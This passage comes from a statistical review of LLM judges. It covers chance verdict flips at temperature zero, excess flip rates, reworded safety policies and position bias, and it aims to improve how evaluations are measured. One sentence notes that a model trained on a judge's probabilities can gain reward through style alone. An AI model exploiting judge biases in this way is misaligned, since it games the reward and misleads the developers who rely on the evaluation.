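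At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same verdict. On commercial servers it often doesn't. Ayyagari lists three likely causes from earlier work:

- Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many users' requests the server is processing together.
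- Many large models send each token through only some of their internal sub-networks, and the choice can depend on the other requests.
- A provider may run the same model on different hardware.

Each of these changes the probabilities only slightly, but that is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Everything the model writes afterwards may then differ too. Ayyagari measured the flips but didn't test which cause produced them.

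### How often judges contradict themselves

Ayyagari ran four judges at temperature zero with the model version fixed. Ten models had each answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from real users' requests, and the 805 prompts of a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer from an older GPT-4 model, ten times over. The answers stayed the same throughout, so only the judge could vary. The table shows how often two runs disagreed:

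| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from coin tosses. This rate was similar for all four judges, at 34% to 40%. The judges differed mainly in how many comparisons received more than one verdict. Unlike repeat disagreement, that number grows with the number of runs, because each extra run is another chance for a different verdict, so it can be compared only between studies with the same number of runs.

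The true flip rates may be higher, because some providers store the response to a prompt and return it when the same prompt arrives again, and Ayyagari didn't prevent this. A few of Haiku's verdicts did change, so the provider can't have reused every response, but frequent reuse could explain part of the forty-fold gap between Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard. Adding a unique, meaningless code to each prompt prevents reuse but slightly alters the prompt.

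Most of these flips cancelled out in the totals. Across the ten runs, no judge changed its overall verdict on whether a model beat the reference, and Gemini always put the same five models at the top. Rankings of closely matched models were less stable. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed between the two runs in more than half of all pairs.

Yagubyan ran two older judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times on each of 29 questions at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the question's most common verdict. On the median question, the rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. One question reached 56%, which is possible only because ties counted as a third verdict. The rates also varied by type of question. GPT-4o-mini's rate was highest on coding (39%, against 22% for GPT-4.1-mini), while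 GPT-4.1-mini had the higher rate on reasoning (32% against 11%). Researchers therefore can't assume that one judge's rate of chance flips applies to another.

Some of this disagreement isn't chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. A judge that favors the first answer would therefore appear to contradict itself. The answers in each pair were also deliberately close in quality, which makes flips more common.

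A simple formula converts Yagubyan's minority shares to Ayyagari's scale. If a share *m* of runs gives the minority verdict, two runs disagree when one falls in the minority and the other in the majority, which has probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). A minority share of 10% therefore corresponds to a disagreement rate of 18%. (With observed counts from *N* runs, the result should also be multiplied by *N*/(*N* − 1).)

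The conversion works for single questions but not for averages. Converting the average of 13.6% gives 24%, which is too high because disagreement rises more slowly as *m* approaches one half. Yagubyan also reports averages for the 14 steadier questions (2.9%) and the 15 less steady ones (23.6%). Converting these separately and averaging the results gives 22%, which is still an upper limit if ties are rare. On the same scale, these judges may have contradicted themselves about four times as often as Gemini did on Arena-Hard, whereas the unconverted figures give a ratio below three.

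At temperature zero, the minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. One question still split evenly over ten runs.

Newer LLM judges still change some verdicts when a prompt is repeated. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent the same prompts twice to five LLM judges from 2026. On general questions, from coding to role play, between 1.8% (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 9.3% (Claude Haiku 5.5) of verdicts changed. On mathematics and science questions, only 0.4% to 2.6% changed, so a study should measure repeat disagreement on the same items it uses to test its style edit. The study couldn't set the temperature to zero for every judge, because three of its seven LLM judges don't accept a temperature setting.

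### What the excess flip rate measures

The excess flip rate subtracts repeat disagreement from the flip rate. A short calculation shows that this difference does not exactly isolate the flips that style caused.

Take one item. Let *p* be the judge's chance of picking the targeted answer in its plain version, and *q* the chance in its styled version. If the runs are independent, the verdict flips when the judge picks the targeted answer in one version and not in the other:

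flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Two runs of the plain version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting this from the flip rate gives

excess = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

The first factor, *q* − *p*, is the effect of style on this item. The second lies between −1 and 1, depends only on how the judge treats the plain version, and is negative whenever *p* is above one half.

Suppose the judge picks an answer with probability *p* = 0.80 in its plain version and *q* = 0.95 in its styled version. The flip rate between versions is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 23%, and the repeat disagreement on the plain version is 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32%. The excess is 23 − 32 = −9 percentage points, even though style raised the judge's chance of picking the answer by 15 points. The excess is negative because the calculation subtracts the plain version's repeat disagreement, which is higher than the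 styled version's.

If *p* is exactly one half, the excess is zero however large the effect of style is. Suppose a judge gives a particular verdict 50% of the time on the plain version and 90% of the time on the restyled one. Its verdicts on the two versions differ half the time, but so do its verdicts on two runs of the plain version.

Lukassen and colleagues use the same measure and state that it can slightly understate a bias but never overstates it. It can't overstate a bias because the multiplier never makes the excess larger than the movement itself. The understatement is sure to be slight only for consistent judges. When *p* is close to 0 or 1, the multiplier is close to 1 or −1, and any large movement must be away from the judge's usual verdict, so the excess is positive and nearly equal to the size of the movement. The 29.9-point excess that Ye and colleagues' data gave for emotional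 wording is trustworthy because GPT-4o had repeated 99.8% of those verdicts. For a judge that often changes its verdict on the same prompt, the excess can miss the effect entirely.

Even so, some correction is better than none. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer without writing any text, and six of these repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the general questions. Before repeat disagreement was subtracted from the flip counts, the typical model of this kind looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in 8 of 11 bias tests. Afterward, it looked more robust in only 3. The LLM judges had more chance flips, which had made them seem more biased.

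The same researchers used a permutation test to check whether an excess could be due to chance. If an edit has no effect, the edited prompt is just another repeat of the original. So they randomly shuffled which of an item's verdicts counted as the repeat and which as the edited version, did this 10,000 times, and counted how often the shuffled data gave an excess at least as large as the real one. A significant result is good evidence of an effect, but a non-significant result is weaker evidence of no effect, because a real effect can produce an excess of zero.

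### Subtracting chance flips from both versions

The problem disappears if the researcher repeats the styled prompt too. Two runs of the styled version disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the two repeat disagreements gives

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*q* − *p*)²

This is zero only if style didn't move the judge, and it is never negative. It also has the same value whichever direction the judge moved:

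| Chance when plain | Chance when styled | Flip rate | Excess, plain repeats only (points) | Excess, both repeats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 23% | −9 | 2.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 23% | +13.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 41% | +9 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% | 0 | 16 |

The result is a squared change, so its square root gives the size of the change. In the 400-item example, the flip rate was 12% and repeat disagreement averaged 5.5% over the two versions. The difference is 0.065, and its square root is about 0.25. Style therefore moved the judge's chance of picking the targeted answer by about 25 percentage points on a typical item, although the net shift was only 5 points.

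A typical movement of 25 points could mean that every item moved by about that much, or that most items didn't move and a few moved a great deal. Combined with the net shift of 5 points, it also suggests that some items moved away from the styled answer. No movement can be larger than 1, so squaring a movement never makes it larger, and the average size of the movements must be at least their average square, 0.065. If every movement had been toward the styled answer, the net shift would have been at least 6.5 points. The gap is small enough that sampling error could explain it, but a larger gap would be firm evidence of movement in both directions.

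The calculation needs at least four verdicts per item, two for each version. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the plain verdicts and *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ the styled ones, each counted as 1 for the targeted answer and 0 for the other. The product

(*Y*₁ − *X*₁)(*Y*₂ − *X*₂)

averages (*q* − *p*)² over repeated runs. It is 1 if both pairs flipped in the same direction, −1 if they flipped in opposite directions and 0 if either pair stayed the same. The mean of these products over all items is the estimate, and their standard deviation divided by √*n* is its standard error. In the 400-item example, the product can differ from zero only on the 12% of items whose first pair flipped, so the standard error is at most 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for the typical movement is then no wider than about 18 to 31 points.

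If the judge can also declare a tie, the same subtraction gives half the sum of the squared changes in the three probabilities. The method assumes the runs are independent. If the provider returns stored responses to repeated prompts, disagreement between repeats will be too low and the movement will look too large.

### A study of rewritten safety policies

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), is one of the most thorough uses of the excess flip rate. The judges read a record of what an AI agent did and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent's behavior was safe. The researchers reworded the policy but kept the records the same. The study measures sensitivity to the wording of a judge's instructions rather than to the style of an answer, but the statistics are the same.

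Three of the rewrites were meant to keep the policy's meaning. One changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. Another used synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared the rewrites with the original on six points, including how strong the prohibitions were and which exceptions applied. The researchers replaced any rewrite that the annotators didn't unanimously accept. Two other rewrites deliberately changed the policy slightly.

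Each judge ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero, which gives three pairs of runs per item for measuring repeat disagreement. For confidence intervals, the researchers resampled whole items 10,000 times. They also decided in advance that an excess would need to be above 5 points to matter in practice. The results for the three rewrites that kept the meaning were:

| Judge | Repeat disagreement | Excess: sentence structure | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exceptions first | Excess: all three |
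|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Before chance flips were subtracted, GPT-5.4-mini flipped 7.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.3%. After the subtraction, Claude Haiku has the higher rate, because chance accounts for most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips but less than half of Claude Haiku's. In one case, DeepSeek judged an agent that had republished copyrighted health information. It answered "safe" in all three runs with the original policy and "unsafe" when synonyms replaced some of the policy's words.

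The paper's headline result is that rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond chance, the figure for DeepSeek with exceptions first. The confidence interval for that figure is 3.2 to 14.6 points, so the true excess could be below the 5-point threshold. Gemini's excess for sentence structure was higher, at 10.4 points, and is the only result in the table whose interval lies entirely above 5 points.

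Gemini's figures are also the least reliable. It often returned output with no readable verdict, and its 7.6-point excess leaves those cases out. Counting unreadable responses to rewritten policies as flips raises the excess to 26.6 points. When the researchers later collected new data, Gemini's repeat disagreement had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%, and its excess for sentence structure had fallen from 10.4 points to 2.1. They note that providers may have changed the models between collections, a risk that alternating between original and rewritten policies guards against. The number of repeats had much less effect, as going from three runs to six within the new data changed the overall excess by at most 0.8 points.

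Weng and colleagues' proof that their estimate is unbiased shows that it equals, on average, the flip rate minus the original prompt's repeat disagreement. The proof does not support their claim that the subtraction removes the effect of chance exactly, because this difference, (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), can be zero or negative even when an edit has affected the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's −0.8 points is therefore weak evidence that rewording had no effect on it, particularly as this judge gave a different verdict on 6.3% of repeats. The two-sided correction would settle whether rewording had an effect, but it requires repeating the rewritten prompts too, and each ran only once.

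The choice of reference verdict can also push the excess below zero. Weng and colleagues used the majority of the three original runs as each item's reference. A majority varies less than a single run, so a new run differs from it less often. For an item with *p* = 0.80, a new run differs from a single earlier run 32% of the time but from a majority of three only 26% of the time. If a study counts flips against the majority and then subtracts the disagreement rate between single runs, an edit with no effect shows an excess of about −6 points on such an item.

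The study checked that the judges were responding to the policy at all. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts for the four main judges. Of the 398 flips, 397 went from "unsafe" to "safe".

Weng and colleagues also asked whether verdicts flipped mainly on hard cases. One of their datasets had two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. They called a record clear if the labels agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. The excess was about the same for both kinds, so rewording changes verdicts even where the human labels agree. It was 2.7 points on clear records and 3.8 on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 and 4.0 for Claude, and 3.7 and 3.3 for DeepSeek.

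A second statistic from this comparison, the share of all flips that happened on clear records with a rewrite that kept the policy's meaning, is less informative because it includes chance flips and depends on the mix of records. The share ranged from 18% to 43%, and the researchers treat these flips as measurement failures. For Claude and DeepSeek, two thirds of the labeled records were clear and three of the five rewrites kept the meaning, so 40% of flips would fall in this group if they were spread evenly across records and rewrites. The observed shares were 31% for Claude and 43% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.6 Sol also had 31%, with no measurable excess.

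The ranking of judges also depended on the policy. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini had the largest excess of the four main judges (6.1 points) and Claude had the smallest (0.5 points).

### Why a lower temperature doesn't solve the problem

Much of the noise comes from random sampling, but Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead of repeating the prompt, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

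Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. With one run per question at temperature 1, the variance of the scores is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random part, and four runs per question halve the total variance. Temperature zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1. This removes the random part but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single run at temperature 1, and more runs cannot reduce it.

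Lower temperature can also change average accuracy. If the model's chances of being right on different items are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it is right two thirds of the time at temperature 1 and three quarters of the time at temperature zero.

The same rounding also distorts the measured effect of style. At temperature zero, a shift that stays on one side of 0.5, like the earlier rise from 0.55 to 0.70, disappears, while a shift that crosses 0.5 is exaggerated. If a style edit raises a judge's chance of picking the targeted answer from 0.45 to 0.55 on every item, the net shift is 10 points at temperature 1 and 100 points at temperature zero. Temperature zero can therefore make an effect look much smaller or much larger, depending on how many items lie near 0.5.

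Lukassen and colleagues tested models that report probabilities and found that these often shift without crossing the boundary that would change the verdict. In four tests (fake citations, swapped answer order, claims about majority opinion and emotional tone), the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts, about as often as the verdict flipped. In most tests, the flips were concentrated among uncertain verdicts. Of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, 30% flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone was an exception, as were citations added to the better answer, which flipped even confident verdicts. Shifts that leave the verdict unchanged still matter when developers use a judge's probabilities as a training signal, because a model can then get a higher reward through style.

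This account of temperature zero fits judges that give their verdict immediately. A judge that reasons first follows a single line of reasoning at temperature zero, which may not lead to the verdict it would reach most often at temperature 1. A small edit near the beginning can also change the line of reasoning, and so the verdict, even if the judge's average preference stays nearly the same.

If a judge will run at temperature zero in practice, that is also the right setting for the study, because its users will see only the shifts that change the verdict. Otherwise it is better to keep the judge's normal temperature and run each version several times, although this leaves budget for fewer items. Repeats are still necessary at temperature zero, where GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on nearly 7% of identical prompts.

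## Swapping the order of the two answers

Some judges tend to pick whichever answer comes first, and others whichever comes second. This *position bias* can be several times as large as the effect of a style edit. In an order swap, the judge compares the same two answers again in reverse order. The swap measures the bias and, with the right design, keeps it out of the estimated effect of style.

### The outcomes of a swap

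Call the two answers X and Y. If the judge may declare a tie, a swap can end in five ways:

- The judge picks the same answer in both orders.
- It picks the first slot twice, which means X when X comes first and Y when Y comes first.
- It picks the second slot twice.
- It declares a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other.
- It declares a tie in both orders.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a *strict reversal* when the judge picks the same slot in both orders. Its *total order disagreement* also includes pairs that the judge calls a tie in only one order. The paper also reports *winner coverage*, the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders. Without this measure, a judge that called every pair a tie would look perfect, because its verdicts would never depend on the order.

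Judges usually name a position, such as "A" or "B", so the analyst has to convert each verdict into the answer it refers to. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) does this before any analysis of order. Without this step, a judge that picked the same answer in both orders would seem to have changed its verdict.

### Chance reversals and position bias

A judge with no position bias can still reverse its verdict when the two answers are swapped. If it picks X with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This equals its repeat disagreement, the rate at which it gives different verdicts on the same prompt. A researcher therefore needs to compare the reversal rate with repeat disagreement to tell whether the judge has a position bias. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) makes this comparison for five judges of edited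 images. Swapping the two images reversed up to 60.9% of verdicts, while repeating the same prompt changed only 1.0% to 10.5%.

The direction of the reversals is also informative. Let *p*₁ be the judge's chance of picking X when X comes first, and *p*₂ its chance of picking X when X comes second. Then

chance of picking the first slot twice = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂)

chance of picking the second slot twice = *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)

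The difference between the rates of the two kinds of reversal is *p*₁ − *p*₂, the amount X gains from coming first. Random variation alone makes both kinds equally likely, so an imbalance indicates position bias. McNemar's test can check for this imbalance, with the two kinds of reversal in place of the two kinds of flip.

The reversal rate alone can sometimes rule out chance. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested judges from four older families of open models and found that 55.4% of pairs reversed. Independent random verdicts can't produce a rate above 50%, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is never larger than one half, where *p* is the chance of picking a given answer in either order. The judges also picked the first slot in 78% of verdicts, so in nearly all the reversals they must have picked the first slot both times. However, a rate below 50% doesn't rule out position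 bias.

### Crossing style with order

To separate the effect of style from that of order, a study can show the targeted answer in four ways: plain and first, plain and second, styled and first, and styled and second. The hypothetical shares below show how often the judge picks that answer in each case. Averaged over the two orders, they match the 51% and 56% in the earlier 400-item example.

| | Targeted answer first | Targeted answer second | Average |
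|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| **Styled** | 64% | 48% | 56% |
| **Effect of style (points)** | +4 | +6 | +5 |

The style effect is the average of +4 and +6, or +5 points. The order effect is the average of 18 (60 − 42) and 16 (64 − 48), or 17 points.

Suppose the software always puts the plain version of the targeted answer first and the styled version second. The study would compare 60% with 48% and report that style lowered the answer's share by 12 points. The −12 is the style effect of +5 minus the order effect of 17. If the positions were reversed, the study would report a gain of 22 points. Collecting more items would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

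Keeping the order the same for both versions avoids this error, but a study that always showed the targeted answer second would estimate the effect only for that position. If the order varies randomly between items and stays the same within each item, two verdicts per item are enough to estimate the average effect. Judging both versions in both orders takes four verdicts per item, but it also measures the order effect and gives each item the same weight in both orders. The analyst averages the two style differences for each item, then calculates the mean and standard error over items as before. In a study of 400 items, the estimates of +4 and +6 would each have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gap between them could easily be chance.

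*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that calls in only one order can't measure the order effect, however many there are. It also compared two ways of using a fixed number of calls to detect that a judge had become more sensitive to the wording of its prompt. One tested more wordings in a single order, and the other tested half as many in both orders. They worked about equally well for a Qwen judge. For a Gemma judge with 64 calls, using both orders detected the change 95.9% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a single order.

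Some published studies show the two answers in only one order. When Ayyagari compared answers with those of a reference model, the reference answer always came first. The fixed order doesn't affect how often repeated verdicts on the same pair disagree, but any preference for the first slot would lower every model's win rate against the reference. In CALM, the set of bias tests by Ye and colleagues, the better answer always came first, so a judge that favored the first slot would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues noticed this when they reused the data, and put the better answer first in half of the items.

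### Keeping only verdicts that survive a swap

Many researchers handle position bias by trusting a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses *consistent accuracy*, which counts a judge as correct only if it identifies the better answer in both orders.

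Such rules can be sensible when the aim is to pick winners cautiously. They are a poor way to measure style, because style affects which verdicts survive. Take 100 items and a judge with no randomness. On 60 items the choice is clear, and the targeted answer wins 30 and loses 30 in every version and order. The other 40 are close calls, on which the judge picks whichever answer comes first. A style edit then tips 10 of the close calls, so that the targeted answer wins them in both orders. The estimated effect depends on the rule:

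| Rule | Plain | Styled | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average both orders | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| Drop reversed pairs, separately for each version | 30 of 60 (50%) | 40 of 70 (57%) | +7 |
| Keep only items without reversals in either version | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 0 |
| Count a win only if both orders agree, out of all items | 30% | 40% | +10 |

Keeping only items without reversals in either version removes every item that the edit affected, even though this rule looks the most careful. The share of consistent verdicts also rises from 60% to 70%, but this isn't evidence that style makes the judge more reliable.

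Consistent accuracy can also miss an effect of the edit. If the targeted answer is always the wrong one, the judge is right in both orders on the same 30 items before and after the edit. Consistent accuracy therefore stays at 30%, even though accuracy averaged over both orders falls from 50% to 45%. The average falls because the judge now gets the 10 close calls wrong in both orders, but consistent accuracy already counted them as failures when the judge got them right in only one.

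Real judges reverse their verdicts mostly on close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking and on 66% of the closest pairs. Dropping reversals would therefore remove about a third of the closest pairs but only 4% of those furthest apart. Lukassen and colleagues found that cues also tend to flip uncertain verdicts, so the pairs most likely to be dropped are those on which style has the most influence.

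A judge that picks the same answer in both orders may still have no real preference, because a judge that decided by coin toss would do so half the time.

### Averaging both orders or modeling the order effect

Averaging keeps every item. If the judge picks a different answer when the order is swapped, each answer wins once, so the targeted answer gets half a win, as it would for a tie. Averaging can recover a good deal of information even from a badly biased judge. In Brocai and Becker's study, the small model Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the pairs of school texts. Yet the ranking from its comparisons in both orders correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs.

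Strong position bias can hide an effect of style in the average. A judge that always picks the first answer gives the targeted answer a 50% win rate across the two orders, whatever its style. Awuni and colleagues make a similar point about their own averages, in which any real preference between two answers disappears if the verdict reverses when the answers are swapped.

A statistical model with an order term can correct for this. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each answer a score and each judge a constant *b* for its position preference. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the judge picks X:

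log-odds of picking X = score of X − score of Y + *b* if X comes first

log-odds of picking X = score of X − score of Y − *b* if X comes second

A positive *b* means the judge favors the first slot. Setting *b* to zero gives an estimate of what the judge would do without position bias.

Suppose X and Y have equal scores, and a style edit adds 0.5 to the score of X. Without position bias, the judge's chance of picking X rises from 50% to 62%. With a position bias of *b* = 2, it rises from 88% to 92% when X comes first and from 12% to 18% when X comes second. Averaged over the two orders, it rises from 50% to 55%, an effect of 5 points, while the model gives 12. The two methods nearly agree when the bias is milder. For the shares in the four-cell table, the model gives 5.1 points and averaging gives 5.0.

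The average is the right figure for a judge that will run in both orders in practice, because it describes the verdicts people will get. The model is more useful for comparing how strongly two judges respond to style when one has much more position bias.

The model can sometimes estimate *b* even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A appears before B, B before C, and C before A. The score differences around this circle add up to zero, so if the judge favors the first answer in all three comparisons, position bias must be the reason. Cai and colleagues give a general rule for which sets of comparisons allow this. If a fixed reference answer always comes first, as in Ayyagari's comparisons, there is no such circle, and a preference for the first slot can't be distinguished from the reference answer being better.

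Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use a similar order term and add a probability of a tie. They prove that researchers can't determine from forced choices how often the judge would have preferred to declare a tie, because few ties or many could produce the same choices. In their simulations, estimates from a single order remained clearly biased, while paired swaps recovered the judge's position preference.

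Both models assume that a judge has one position preference that applies to every item. If a judge favors the first slot on some items and the second on others, *b* can be near zero even though order changes many verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, therefore reports both the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped and a fitted order term for eight judges. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose order term wasn't clearly different from zero in either of the two conditions. Most of the others favored the second version, and Llama-4-Maverick favored the first.

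Averaging doesn't need this assumption, so it is the safer choice for the main estimate. But it doesn't make a judge accurate. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, in discussing order effects, that averaging combines a model's preferences without correcting them.

### Order effects in comparisons of news summaries

Zarei and colleagues show that position bias can be large and changeable. Four language models summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Because judges strongly favored longer summaries, the researchers had the models rewrite them until nearly all were within 10% of the same target length. Four LLM judges then compared every pair of summaries of each article in both orders, 1,200 pairs in all, and had to pick a winner each time. The researchers used two layouts, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries.

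Between 24% and 53% of pairs reversed, depending on the judge and the layout. The table divides the reversals by direction, as percentages of all pairs:

| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
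| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. Judges favored the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, though GPT-OSS-120b did so by only one point with the article last. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first. It favored the second slot in both layouts here, but in Yagubyan's study it favored the first, which won most of its runs on 21 of 29 questions. A measurement of position bias therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt and task, and a researcher who changes the layout needs to measure it again.

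The researchers also repeated identical prompts for 50 of the articles, using the layout with the article last, and measured how often the verdicts disagreed. Subtracting this rate from the reversal rate leaves about 44 points for GPT-4o-mini, 36 for GPT-5-mini, 29 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 for GPT-OSS-120b.

GPT-OSS-120b's reversals split almost evenly between the two slots, but there were more of them than chance would explain. The repeats covered both orders, so the square root of the excess gives the size of a typical change, as it did for style edits. Here it is about 30 points. Order apparently changed this judge's chance of picking a summary substantially on many pairs, but it favored the first slot on some and the second on others. A model with a single order term would therefore show almost no position bias.

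Allowing ties made strict reversals less common in seven of the eight settings, but total order disagreement rose in six, because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, strict reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, but another 26.4% of pairs had a tie in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet with the article first its reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The change in wording alone apparently strengthened its preference for the first slot. A study of style should therefore use the same prompt, with or without a tie option, for both versions of an answer.

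The best combination had the judge assess each summary separately in writing, then compare the two on four criteria, with ties allowed. Total disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when judges compared the summaries on the same criteria without assessments or ties. But that baseline often produced more disagreement than asking which summary was better overall, with no ties allowed. Compared with that simpler question, the combination lowered disagreement in seven settings and raised it in one, from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

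Much of this consistency came from ties. With the combined method, judges declared a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%. Those ties may well be correct, since the summaries being compared covered the same article at the same length, but the study had no human verdicts to check them against. In a study of style, a judge that declares so many ties would leave fewer comparisons in which an edit could change the winner.

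### Position bias in older and newer judges

The judges in the summary study date from 2024 and 2025. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges, five from 2026 and two from 2024, on 439 pairs of answers to general questions. They measured how much more often a verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers than when they repeated the same comparison. The difference was at most 6 percentage points for the 2026 judges, but 37 and 21 points for the two 2024 judges. All seven judged the same pairs with the same instructions, so easier comparisons can't explain the newer judges' improvement.

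Two other studies find less position bias in stronger judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for several MiniMax models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far each of 21 judges' share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50%. The distance was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Without ties, this distance is half the gap between the two kinds of reversal, so 19.2 corresponds to an order effect of about 38 points. A value near zero is less conclusive, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out.

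Some new models still have position bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight models chosen because they return probabilities without writing text. All eight were biased by position, with excesses of up to 24 points, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. This may be partly because the models write no explanation before deciding, but the researchers couldn't separate that effect from other differences.

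The excess is still much larger on summaries (9 to 44 points) than on general questions (at most 6 points). The summaries may have been harder to tell apart. Two studies compared how often a swap changed the verdict on easy and hard pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) made easy pairs from the answers of six models of very different ability, and hard pairs from several answers by one model. Brocai and Becker compared the quarter of pairs whose human ratings were furthest apart with the quarter whose ratings were closest.

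| Judge | Material | Easy or far apart | Hard or close |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Feng and colleagues | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Feng and colleagues | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Feng and colleagues | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| People | Feng and colleagues | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Brocai and Becker, school texts | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Brocai and Becker, student essays | 16% | 38% |

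DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini were also judges in the summary study, where DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed 33% to 53% of its verdicts and GPT-4o-mini reversed 28% to 46%. Both ranges are above the judges' rates on easy pairs, and their upper ends are close to the rates on hard pairs. The figures from Feng and colleagues include chance flips and changes to or from a tie. Their figures for people also include differences between individuals, because a different person judged each order.

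On the school texts, 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's reversals were choices of the first slot, compared with only 3% on the student essays. Brocai and Becker argue that reversals on close pairs are mostly harmless, because even an ideal judge's verdict on two almost equally good texts is close to a coin toss, and errors on such pairs hardly affect a ranking. But coin tosses would favor each slot equally often. A close pair makes position bias more likely to decide the verdict, but doesn't by itself create a preference for one slot.

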